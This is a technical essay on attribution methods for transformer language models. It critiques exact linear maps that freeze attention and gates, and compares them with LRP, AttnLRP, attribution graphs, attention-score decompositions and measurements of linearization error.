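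The shares are the coefficients multiplied by the inputs. The first map attributes the whole output to $x_2$ and the second attributes it all to $x_1$, so two equally exact maps lead to opposite conclusions about which input was responsible. The gradient is the only row that is not an exact map, but it is also the only one that gives the correct response to small changes.

In the workshop version of the paper, Golden justifies the method by pointing out that each activation function contains a linear term. But SwiGLU has a linear term in both branches, and letting both vary would leave a product of two variables, which isn't linear. The method therefore has to freeze one of them, and the algebra doesn't determine which.

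In a real model, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are entries of $xW_1$ and $xW_3$, which come from the same hidden vector $x$. Freezing the Swish branch leaves a linear path through $W_3$, while freezing the other branch leaves a path through $W_1$. Because $W_1$ and $W_3$ are different learned matrices, the two frozen maps will generally have different rows and singular vectors. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, so choosing which branch to freeze in each layer would give up to $2^{28}$ (about 268 million) exact maps of the whole model. Mixtures in other proportions would give infinitely many more.

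### Rules for dividing credit

Researchers have dealt with this choice for years in layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes credit for an output backwards through a network. In a linear layer, each input receives credit in proportion to its contribution. If two inputs contribute 6 and 4 to a sum of 10, they receive 60% and 40% of the credit. When a network multiplies two signals, the product has no separate contributions to compare, so LRP needs another rule for dividing the credit.

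Ali and colleagues freeze attention weights and normalisation factors, which gives all the credit to the values in attention and to the vector being rescaled in normalisation. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, call this rule for products "signal-take-all" and trace it to earlier work on recurrent networks. Golden's treatment of SwiGLU applies the same rule, with the branch without Swish as the signal.

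AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) instead divides the credit for a product equally between its factors. In attention, half of the credit goes to the values and half to the attention weights. The attention weights' half then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys, which receive no credit under the signal-take-all rule.

Arras and colleagues show that equal splitting is as easy to program as freezing. The code writes a product $z$ as $0.5z + 0.5z$ and detaches one half. The output stays the same but the gradient is halved, so multiplying it by the inputs gives each factor half the credit. In the two-input example, with the sigmoid inside Swish frozen, this gives the averaged map in the table. Equal splitting and Golden's method therefore differ only in which terms the code detaches.

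AttnLRP's softmax rule does not preserve the total credit. If all the attention scores are zero, the softmax still produces equal weights, but the rule passes no credit back to the scores. Arras and colleagues compare the missing credit to the share that a bias would absorb. Applying AttnLRP to a whole transformer therefore does not generally give an exact map, even though splitting each product equally does.

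The result of an equal split depends on how the programmer groups the multiplications, so it isn't a neutral choice. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. If the code computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the first split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the pair, and the second gives 6 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the inputs' credits are $(6, 6, 12)$. If the code computes the same function as $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, the credits are $(12, 6, 6)$.

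They found the same effect in two small image classifiers with linear attention, a variant without the softmax. The classifiers shared all their weights and computed the same function, but multiplied the queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two had a correlation of 0.79, whereas any method that depends only on the function would give 1.

The signal-take-all rule avoids this problem, but someone has to choose the signal first. If that choice is $x_3$, then $x_3$ receives all 24 units of credit under either grouping.

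### The same freedom in control theory

Control engineers encounter the same non-uniqueness when designing controllers for nonlinear systems such as aircraft. The system has a state $x$, for example a list of positions and speeds, and its rate of change is a nonlinear function $f(x)$ plus the effect of a control signal $u$. One approach is to write $f(x) = A(x)x$, freeze $A(x)$ at the current state, design a controller for the resulting linear system, and repeat this as the state changes. Engineers call $A(x)x$ a state-dependent coefficient form.

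For a state with two or more numbers, the form is not unique. If $A_1(x)$ and $A_2(x)$ both work, so does any weighted average of them, $\alpha A_1(x) + (1 - \alpha)A_2(x)$. The choice can change the conclusions that an engineer draws. Suppose that $x_1$ changes at the rate $x_1 x_2$ and the control signal directly sets the rate of change of $x_2$:

$$\dot{x}_1 = x_1 x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = u.$$

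At the state $(2, 3)$, $x_1$ is rising at a rate of 6. We can write this rate as $3x_1$, by freezing $x_2$, or as $2x_2$, by freezing $x_1$. In the first linear system, the control signal cannot influence $x_1$, because it acts only on $x_2$, which has become a constant. In the second, the control signal changes $x_2$, which changes $x_1$, as in the real system. An engineer who relied on the first system would therefore wrongly conclude that $x_1$ cannot be controlled.

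A similar mistake can occur with attention, where freezing the attention weights removes the influence of the queries and keys that determine them. Engineers want a controller that works, and they can test each candidate on the real system or a simulation of it. An explanation of a language model needs a comparable test, and reproducing the output at the current input is not one.

### Untrained networks pass the same test

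Golden's algebra holds for any values of the weights. If we replaced every matrix in Llama 3.2 3B with random numbers, each operation would still have the form $A(x) \cdot x$, and the detached Jacobian would still reproduce the output up to rounding error, even though the network would have learned nothing. Exact reconstruction therefore cannot show that a map has captured something the model learned.

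Tests of this kind are a standard precaution in research on explanations. You et al. list sanity checks among the usual ways of assessing faithfulness, citing *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018). If a method gives much the same explanation for a trained network and a randomised one, the explanation can't depend much on what the network has learned.

The reconstruction error fails this check, but the decoded singular vectors would probably pass it. In a random network there is no reason for the strongest output direction to decode to "most" or for weaker ones to decode to "highway" and "exit", so the appearance of related words in a trained model does reflect training. The check is easy to pass, though. The matrix $y\,x^\top/\|x\|^2$ would also pass, because its output direction is that of the model's output $y$, which decodes to something meaningful only in a trained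 model.

We therefore can't use a comparison between trained and random networks to choose between different exact maps of the same trained network. A better test would be to compute several such maps and compare their singular vectors. Golden gives results for only one way of freezing SwiGLU, but one could change what the code detaches to freeze the other branch or split the product equally, using about the same compute. If "highway" and "exit" appeared whichever branch was frozen, the finding would not depend on Golden's choice. It would be hard to say that they describe the model rather than the method if they appeared for only one choice.

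### How far the network's own operations narrow the choice

Golden's detached Jacobian is a product of the network's weight matrices and the attention weights, gates and normalisation factors that the network computed for the prompt, so it is not an arbitrary member of this set. Writing down $y\,x^\top/\|x\|^2$ requires only the input and the output. The existence of this trivial map is therefore not enough to dismiss Golden's results.

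But the reply needs to be more specific than "the map is exact at every step". Golden reports that the method also reproduces the output of each layer and of the attention and MLP modules inside it, which sounds like a far stricter requirement than reproducing the final output. Yet a chain of trivial maps can do the same. If $x_0$ is the input and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the outputs of two successive layers, their trivial maps multiply to

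$$\frac{x_2\,x_1^\top}{\|x_1\|^2} \cdot \frac{x_1\,x_0^\top}{\|x_0\|^2} = \frac{x_2\,x_0^\top}{\|x_0\|^2},$$

which is the trivial map for both layers together. Every step is exact, and the result still contains nothing about the weights.

A different condition excludes this chain. Wherever the network multiplies by a fixed matrix, the map must use that matrix. This is reasonable because no other matrix gives the right result for every input to that step. The detached Jacobian meets the condition, but the trivial map doesn't. The condition leaves a choice of map only where the network multiplies two signals that both depend on the input, or applies a nonlinear function.

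Golden's choice is fairly well justified for attention. The values enter linearly, but the scores pass through a softmax, which gives nonzero weights even when every score is zero. With two tokens, scores of zero give weights of 0.5, and no multiplier can turn zero into 0.5, so a linear map through the scores would not always exist. Freezing is also natural for normalisation, since a single factor rescales the whole vector.

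The case is weaker for SwiGLU. Both branches begin with a learned matrix and are zero when their input is zero, so an exact linear path exists through either. An ordinary ReLU gate is either 0 or 1, so it makes sense to say that it only decides whether the signal passes. The Swish branch is also called a gate, but for large positive inputs Swish is almost the same as its input, so the layer is close to a product of two signals with equal roles.

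It is also not always clear what counts as one of the network's operations. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version of relevance propagation for the graph of elementary steps that the differentiation library records, whereas Golden writes a separate formula for each type of module. Two programmers can write the same function as different sequences of steps, and the $x_1 x_2 x_3$ example shows that this can change the credit. A condition that refers to the network's operations therefore depends partly on how someone wrote the code.

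### Conservation and invariance

Ali and colleagues argue for their rules on the grounds that the rules conserve credit. Conservation is a good reason not to use the gradient to divide the output, because the gradient's shares in the two-input example add up to 11.83 instead of 5.28. But it doesn't help in choosing between exact maps, because the shares from every exact map add up to the output.

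Their experiments provide better evidence, which is stronger for normalisation than for attention. In one test, they measured how quickly the model became confident in the correct answer as they added the words of a film review in order of their scores. On one set of reviews, ordinary gradient times input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the normalisation factors raised it to 0.907, and freezing both raised it to 0.908. On another set, freezing only the attention weights lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911.

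Another possible condition is implementation invariance, which requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same explanation. Equal splitting violates it, as the example with three factors shows. Integrated gradients satisfies it because derivatives depend only on the function and not on the code. If the function is zero when its input is zero and the reference input is also zero, the method even provides an exact linear map, which is the average of the Jacobian along the straight path from zero to the input:

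$$A(x) = \int_0^1 J(tx)\,dt.$$

For the two-input example this gives $(1.4706,\ 0.7812)$, with shares of 2.9412 for $x_1$ and 2.3436 for $x_2$. So requiring invariance can rule out maps that depend on how the code groups its operations and still leave a usable one. But an invariant map's shares may not match the effect of removing an input. In You and colleagues' linear attention experiment, integrated gradients gave identical scores for the two classifiers, as it should, but these scores had a correlation of $-0.37$ with the measured effects of removing pixels. AttnLRP's correlations were 0.07 for one version of the network and $-0.07$ for the other.

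### Agreement with interventions

The most promising way to narrow the choice is to change the model's input and compare each map with the measured effect on the output. Ancona and colleagues proved that one score per input cannot predict the effect of every removal in a nonlinear model, so a researcher can ask only which map ranks the inputs best or correlates most closely with the measured effects.

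You et al. made this comparison on BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, which they trained to classify film reviews. They removed one word at a time and measured the change in the output. On short reviews, the scores from frozen attention had an average correlation of 0.52 with these changes, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. Most of the improvement came from freezing attention in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rule could work better in earlier ones. The best choice may therefore differ between layers, and a method that freezes the same terms in every layer can't account for this.

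Arras and colleagues got a different result with a grammatical task. In a sentence such as "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", not with the nearer noun "cabinet". They explained the model's preference for the correct verb form by scoring each word or word piece, then checked whether the subject was among the two with the highest scores.

| Model | Attention frozen (LRP) | Credit split (AttnLRP) |
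|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 69% | 78% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 78% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75% | 89% |

Splitting the credit worked better on BERT and Llama, and freezing worked better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. Differences between the models' MLPs can't fully explain it. Llama's MLPs multiply two branches, which adds another place where the rules for products can give different results, but neither BERT's nor GPT-2's MLPs contain such a product.

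The result for Llama 3.2 3B, one of the main models in Golden's paper, suggests that freezing attention may not be the best way to trace that model's predictions back to the words of the prompt. However, the test assumes that the model relied on the grammatical subject whenever it chose the right verb. The model could have used another cue, such as a second plural noun, in which case a faithful map would receive a low score. Removing words, as You et al. did, avoids this assumption, but they did so only on BERT. Neither study isolated the choice between the two SwiGLU branches, so the evidence on removing words does not directly support Golden's way of freezing the MLPs.

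## What is lost when gates and attention are held fixed

A frozen map describes how information reached the output under the attention weights and gates computed for one input. It treats those weights and gates as constants, so it doesn't explain why the network computed those values. Every map that freezes attention has this limitation, whichever branch of SwiGLU it follows. The missing explanation hardly matters for some predictions but is nearly everything of interest in others.

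### A two-token lookup

Suppose an attention layer reads from two tokens. The first has a value of $+1$ and a key of $(4, 0)$, and the second has a value of $-1$ and a key of $(0, 4)$. The dot products of a query of $(1, 0)$ with these keys are 4 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.982 and 0.018 (leaving out the usual scaling). The output is $0.982 - 0.018 = 0.964$, so the layer has in effect looked up the first token's value.

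Freezing the attention weights leaves the map $0.982\,v_1 + 0.018\,v_2$ of the two values $v_1$ and $v_2$. This map gives the right output for the original query, but it no longer depends on the query. If the query changes to $(0, 1)$, the scores swap and the layer attends mostly to the second token. The frozen map still gives the old output, because the values haven't changed.

| Query | Scores | Weights | True output | Frozen map |
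|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 4 and 0 | 0.982 and 0.018 | 0.964 | 0.964 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 and 4 | 0.018 and 0.982 | $-0.964$ | 0.964 |

The frozen map is more accurate when only the values change. If the first value falls from 1 to 0.5 and the keys stay the same, the layer and the map both give 0.473.

The ordinary first-order approximation includes the effect of the query, but it also fails here. At scores of 4 and 0 the softmax is almost flat, so the output changes by only about 0.035 per unit of either score. For the swapped query, the approximation gives 0.681, which has the wrong sign. A lookup is hard for any linear description computed at one input. The frozen map also fails for even the smallest change to the query, because it gives the query no effect.

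Language models do this kind of selection often. The simplest example is induction, where a model that has already read "Aunt Sally" reaches "Aunt" again and predicts "Sally". Elhage and colleagues explained this with two attention heads, which are units within an attention layer that each have their own queries, keys and values. A head in an earlier layer adds to the position of "Sally" the information that "Aunt" came just before it. A head in a later layer then matches the second "Aunt" with that information and copies "Sally". When the attention weights are held constant, the explanation still includes the copying of "Sally" but no longer includes the matching that determined where to copy from.

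Retrieval from context has the same structure. If a prompt lists several people's phone numbers and asks for one of them, the name in the question determines which number the model copies. A frozen map for a question about Alice would still copy Alice's number if the question named Bob instead.

### Attribution graphs

The most developed use of frozen attention is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led a model to a particular token on a particular prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built such graphs for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Like Golden, they fix the attention weights and the normalisation denominators at their values for the prompt. For the MLPs, they instead train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs' outputs.

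The transcoder consists of millions of units called features, of which only around a hundred are active at any one token. People can often label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, for example as "the word *digital*" or "say a word that starts with D". Each feature computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and outputs this sum if it exceeds a threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. Between one feature and the next, signals pass only through additions, fixed matrices and frozen numbers, so the input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum:

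$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ on this prompt. The sum also includes terms for the token embeddings and the transcoder's reconstruction error.

Because attribution graphs keep the thresholds active, they can represent a feature that needs both of its inputs, which a map with every gate frozen can't. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from one earlier feature and 2 from another. The total of 5 exceeds the threshold, so the feature outputs 5. Without the first contribution, the total is 2 and the feature switches off. With a frozen gate, the feature would stay on and output 2.

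When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of their test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. To study a single prompt, they add back the missing part of each MLP's output as a constant, so that the replacement gives exactly the model's output. This match has the same weakness as Golden's, because the right constants would make any replacement exact. Ameisen and colleagues say that it does not guarantee that the replacement and the model use the same mechanisms, and they test the graphs by intervening on the model.

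One test used the prompt "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Reversing the sign of the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit. The 8 may match the last digit of 9+9 only by coincidence, because reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that would match 6+6.

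One systematic test removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence that the graph assigned to it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs of features in the same order. Another test made the same change to the model and to its replacement model and compared their responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

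The responses were much less accurate in size than in direction, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation denominators are the cause. That would make sense, because a larger signal in the real model also produces a larger denominator, which shrinks the signal again, and freezing the denominator removes this effect.

These figures provide little evidence about what is lost by freezing attention, because the tests froze it in both the original model and the replacement. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct effects of one feature on another are then "nearly forced" to agree with the graph, and that only the indirect effects through further features are a real test. A correlation of 0.72 is good evidence about how features affect each other while attention is held fixed, but not about whether attention would have changed if it had been free to.

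Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention was not central, and report that this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" for many other prompts. The graph for the Aunt Sally prompt has edges leading straight from "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally" and doesn't show how the second "Aunt" was involved. They also asked the model when the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B and the tokens after it, but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

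Even a successful graph can mislead about individual words. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" but almost no influence from "National". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affected the attention patterns, for instance by helping the model attend to the right words. So a word with a low score may be unimportant, or it may have acted through a part of the model that the method holds fixed, and we can't tell which from the graph alone.

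The approach predates Anthropic's work and has spread beyond language. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) combined transcoders with frozen attention to obtain a strictly linear graph for a given input. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image generator, also treats attention probabilities as constants and describes decomposing them as a separate and harder problem.

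### Explaining the attention scores

A growing literature now asks, in the words of *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), "why did the model attend to this token?" Anthropic's first answer came four months after its attribution graphs. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the scores that enter the softmax. A score is the dot product of a query and a key, and both are linear in the residual stream at their positions. If the residual stream at the query's position is a sum of feature directions $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the one at the key's position is a sum of directions $u_j$ with strengths $b_j$, then

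$$\text{score} = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, b_j \; u_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Further terms cover biases and whatever the features fail to capture.

This method avoids dividing the credit for a product by assigning it to the pair of factors, whereas a frozen map has to give it all to one factor and AttnLRP gives half to each. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue", a "Mary" feature at the last position pairs with a "token after Mary" feature at "Sue". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the two positions pair with each other. Pairs that mix these two groups of features contribute little. The drawback is the number of pairs, since with a hundred active features at each position, one head has 10,000 of them for every two tokens.

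Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. Two features several layers apart can be connected through an enormous number of sequences of heads. To limit each edge to a single attention layer, they describe the residual stream with a new set of features after every layer. They no longer use transcoders, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. They warn that the resulting attributions may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied.

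With this method they could explain several of the earlier failures. For "Aunt Sally", the heads that copy the name respond partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. To check this, they suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" only where these heads compute their attention scores, leaving the content available for copying unchanged. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. A map with frozen attention would have predicted no change.

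In this experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads to get the effect. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to a token, heads in later layers start attending to it and compensate. If so, interventions with frozen attention, such as those behind the 0.72, tend to exaggerate how much a change would matter in the real model. The evidence for this comes from only one prompt.

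On the question about the war, the heads that select the answer respond to "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B. Suppressing these features there and adding them to option A or C changed the model's answer. This explains more than "it said B because of B", but it doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Kamath and colleagues could trace that only in outline, because the relevant inputs came from the part of the residual stream that their features don't capture.

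Explaining a token's score also doesn't fully explain its attention weight, which depends on the other tokens' scores too. In the lookup, the first token had a score of 4 and a weight of 0.982. If the second token had scored 8 instead of 0, the first token's score would still have been 4, but its weight would have been 0.018. A full explanation therefore has to include why the other tokens scored lower, and a long prompt has thousands of them. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that mattered.

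Anthropic's later tool doesn't solve this problem either. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examine single heads over a wide range of texts, one pair of tokens at a time. They note that their analysis would not reveal a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B". They also found that explaining individual attention scores isn't enough to establish a head's general rule. One head links the two parts of a year such as 1776, which is split into the tokens "1" and "776". The explanations for single examples suggested that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tested all of those years, the head attended strongly only up to 1986.

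Luger and colleagues' study of rhyme is the clearest case of what frozen attention hides. In a poem, one head attends from "gleam" back to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break. Features for the vowel sound explain the attention score. The copying is the same as in an ordinary induction head, and they conclude that the head is unusual only in how it selects where to attend. A frozen map would show a line break copied from one position to another, and it would look the same if the head had matched identical words or counted tokens.

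Other groups have tried to replace attention layers with simpler parts, as transcoders do for MLPs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, train a sparse substitute made of many simpler units. In the 2025 version of the paper, groups of units share queries and keys, and performance dropped significantly when these had fewer dimensions. This suggests that a typical unit matches on several properties at once. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs with such units for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the feature pairs that contribute to where each unit attends.

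Two further approaches avoid the need for a substitute model that is faithful to the original. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) works on the original model and looks for the signals behind each attention decision in a single run. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that it attends to fewer tokens. To account for 90% of the average edge in an attribution graph, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2. This makes the retrained model's routes much easier to list, but they may differ from the original model's.

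None of these methods has settled the question. Luger and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to do for an attention layer what transcoders do for an MLP. Many researchers expect that it is common for one behaviour to be spread over several heads, but Luger and colleagues have not found a confirmed example in a real language model.

### The argument from discrete prompts

Golden concedes that the detached Jacobian would be very different a short distance away in embedding space, but replies that no real prompt lies there. This is a good answer to critics who test the map by adding slight noise to the embedding of "bridge". The same answer would not work for an image classifier, because photographs can change by tiny amounts.

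But the fact that prompts are discrete also weakens Golden's case, because the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or deletes a whole token. That edit usually moves the prompt much farther through embedding space than the short distance over which, by Golden's own account, the map already changes drastically. A local description has the best chance of being right for small changes, and discrete prompts rule those out.

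A simple identity shows what a replacement does. Let $x_i$ be the embeddings of the old prompt and $J_i$ its frozen matrices, and let $x_i'$ and $J_i'$ be those of the new prompt, with the same number of tokens. The change in the output is exactly

$$y' - y = \sum_i J_i\,(x_i' - x_i) \;+\; \sum_i (J_i' - J_i)\,x_i'.$$

The first sum is the effect of changing the embeddings while keeping the old matrices, and the second is the effect of changing the matrices. The product rule makes the same split for very small changes. The old map predicts only the first sum. If a single token has changed, the first sum has one term, but the second can involve every token in the prompt because each matrix depends on the whole prompt. In the lookup, with the two values as the embeddings, the first sum is 0 and the second is $-1.928$, which is the whole change.

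Computing a new map for the new prompt doesn't help predict the new output, because it requires running the model on that prompt, which already produces the output. The two maps can still show afterwards how much of the change came from each sum. It would be useful to know the typical proportions for ordinary edits, such as replacing "bridge" with "tunnel" in the Marin prompt. Golden does not report them, though they require only two sets of matrices per edit.

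Existing evidence on attention suggests that the second sum can be large. In one text about a trip to Zambia, Luger and colleagues found a head that attended with a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a", and the later head responds to places that don't belong together. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A map that kept the old weight after this change would overstate what the head carries from "a" by a factor of about eleven. Substituting each of the other 51 African countries gave a median weight of 0.27, so a typical swap of one foreign country for another still cut the weight by more than two thirds.

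They had picked this head because it was interesting, and one head's weight is not the model's output. An example from Kamath and colleagues does involve the output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for a yes or no answer to whether the colour of a banana is yellow, it says "Yes", and with "red" in place of "yellow" it says "No". Both answers depend on information from "banana", but the features there differed only slightly between the two prompts, in ways that didn't explain the opposite answers. The difference was in which heads carried the information, with one set attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't.

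To confirm this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first set of heads to the second, and the answer flipped to "No". The answer therefore depends largely on which set attends. A frozen map for the yellow prompt keeps that prompt's attention pattern, so substituting the embedding of "red" can't shift attention to the second set.

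Golden writes that the input directions of the singular vectors capture which features of the tokens "drive the computation". This is a causal claim, and the exact match at one prompt doesn't support it. Questions of cause are generally about what would happen if something were replaced. For example, asking whether the model said "most" because of "Marin" means asking what it would have said with a different place name. Golden could respond that the detached Jacobian only describes the computation for one prompt and was never meant to predict the effects of edits. That would be consistent, but it would mean giving up the causal claim.

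### What a fixed route explains well

Many good questions are about what happens after the attention weights are set. If a head attends to "Sally", one can ask what it copies from there, which later features respond to that information, and whether those features raise or lower the score of the predicted word. A map with frozen attention works well for these questions because attention combines the values linearly once the weights are fixed.

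An account that holds attention fixed is most useful where the model mainly combines facts and attends to the obvious places. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph that Ameisen and colleagues computed has two main paths. One leads from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and the other from the name to basketball. Suppressing the features on either path had a large effect on the prediction but a comparatively small effect on the features of the other path, as expected of parallel paths. The graph doesn't explain why the model attended to "Jordan", but that omission matters little here.

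A fixed route can also give a decent prediction for an edited prompt if the edit leaves the route nearly unchanged, because the second sum is then small. Running the model once on the new prompt gives its attention weights, gate values and normalisation factors, which can be compared with the old ones without computing any matrices. If they have barely changed, the old map also describes the new prompt. If a few heads now attend to different tokens, as in the banana example, those heads are the first place to look for an explanation.

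## How far a linear approximation holds around one input

The Jacobian gives a model's response to very small changes in its input, and its predictions get worse as the changes grow. We can calculate how quickly they get worse for a simple function like $x^2$, but we have to measure it for a language model, where it depends on the layer and on the direction and size of the change. A measurement from one layer doesn't describe the whole network, because an error in an early layer passes through all the later ones.

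### One layer

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that, in five of seven families of open-weight models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. To see which parts, they computed the Jacobian of the second layer in such a pair. To check how far they could rely on the Jacobian, they measured the error of its linear approximation for single layers, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B.

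Let $a$ be the vector that the first layer adds at one token. They added $\alpha a$ to the second layer's input for values of $\alpha$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, which weakens or exaggerates the first layer's contribution by up to half. If $b(\Delta)$ is what the second layer adds to the residual stream after a change of $\Delta$ in its input, the error is

$$\text{err}(\Delta) = \frac{\|b(\Delta) - b(0) - J\Delta\|}{\|b(\Delta) - b(0)\|}.$$

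This measure is strict because it compares the error with the change in the output, not with the output itself. For example, when the input to Swish goes from 2 to 2.1, the first-order approximation is off by about 0.01% of the output but 0.2% of the change.

In 46 randomly selected pairs of layers where the second counteracts the first, the error was consistently around 5% for $|\alpha|$ below 0.1. The listed values of $\alpha$ are multiples of 0.1, so this figure presumably describes steps of exactly 0.1. When error is measured this way, the part that comes from curvature grows in proportion to the step, so the 5% can't be applied to replacing the whole contribution. The figure also covers only one direction, which the second layer encounters in every forward pass, and the error could be larger or smaller in the direction from "bridge" to "tunnel".

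A 5% error in the layer's response can be a much larger relative error in the residual stream, which carries the sum of the change and the response. Many of the strongest components of $a$ lay along directions where the second layer cancelled an increase almost completely. Suppose a change along one of these directions has a length of 1, and the Jacobian predicts a response of $-1$, but the true response is $-0.95$. The approximation predicts that nothing is left of the change, but 0.05 of it reaches the next layer. Along other directions, the second layer added about half of the change again, so a 5% error in the response is 0.025 out of a total of 1.5, or less than 2%.

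A cruder measure, the cosine similarity between $a$ and the second layer's output, fell roughly linearly over a much wider range, from $\alpha = -1$, which removes the first layer's contribution, to $\alpha = 1$, which doubles it. The correction began to weaken only beyond $\alpha = 2$. But a single number can change linearly while a vector of 4,096 numbers doesn't, so this is no evidence that the Jacobian is accurate over that range.

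### How errors grow with depth

Suppose every layer multiplies a small change by a factor $s$, and the first layer's curvature makes the linear prediction 5% too low. The second layer receives a change $s$ times as large. If it has the same curvature, its own relative error is $s$ times 5%, because relative error grows with the size of the change. After $L$ layers the total is roughly

$$5\% \times (1 + s + s^2 + \dots + s^{L-1}).$$

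If each layer halves the change, the total error never exceeds 10%. If the change keeps its size ($s = 1$), the error reaches 50% after ten layers, and if each layer doubles it, the error reaches 35% after three. These figures assume the worst case, in which all the errors point in the same direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors may be nearly at right angles to each other, and ten layers with $s = 1$ would then give a total error of about 16%.

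*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) examines how much real layers stretch a change. They computed Jacobians for the separate parts of each layer in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. The largest singular value of the MLP's Jacobian was above 1 in every layer, so each MLP stretched changes in at least one direction. They also calculated the average squared stretching factor across directions, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the number of dimensions. This was also above 1 in all but the first few layers.

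Attention's largest singular value was also above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Jaca and colleagues attribute the growth to attention weights that change with the input, but frozen weights could also produce it. If 100 positions all attend to one token, a change in that token's value vector appears 100 times, and the combined change over all positions is ten times as long as the original change.

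RMSNorm counteracts the stretching. It removes any change along the vector itself and divides by the root mean square, so a given change has less effect once the residual stream has grown. The residual connection carries the original change forward regardless of how the attention layer and MLP transform it.

To see the combined effect, they made tiny changes to one token's embedding and tracked them through the network. The changes grew rapidly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle and shrank in the last layers. In the simple model above, $s$ would be well above 1 at the start, near 1 for most of the depth and below 1 at the end. Errors would then accumulate mostly through the middle. These sizes are absolute lengths, but a change's effect on the next layer depends on its length relative to the residual stream.

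They also varied the size $r$ of the initial change, which was between $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ and $5 \times 10^{-4}$ in the main experiments. In the middle layers, the size of the resulting change was proportional to $r^{0.993 \pm 0.007}$, and a linear response would give an exponent of 1. This is good evidence that the network responds linearly to changes this small. The exponent doesn't measure the error of the Jacobian, because it depends only on the length of the resulting change and not on its direction. The frozen map would pass the same test, since its predicted change is always exactly proportional to $r$, even where it points in the wrong direction.

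This test works only for a limited range of $r$. At smaller values, rounding in 16-bit arithmetic hid the effect, and larger values might have changed the model's first generated token, which the experiment was designed to avoid. Even when the change was tiny, in about 90% of cases the model first generated the same tokens as it did without the change, then chose a different one, after which the two texts quickly diverged. So an accurate linear account of a single forward pass still doesn't extend to the text that the model goes on to write.

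### Attribution patching

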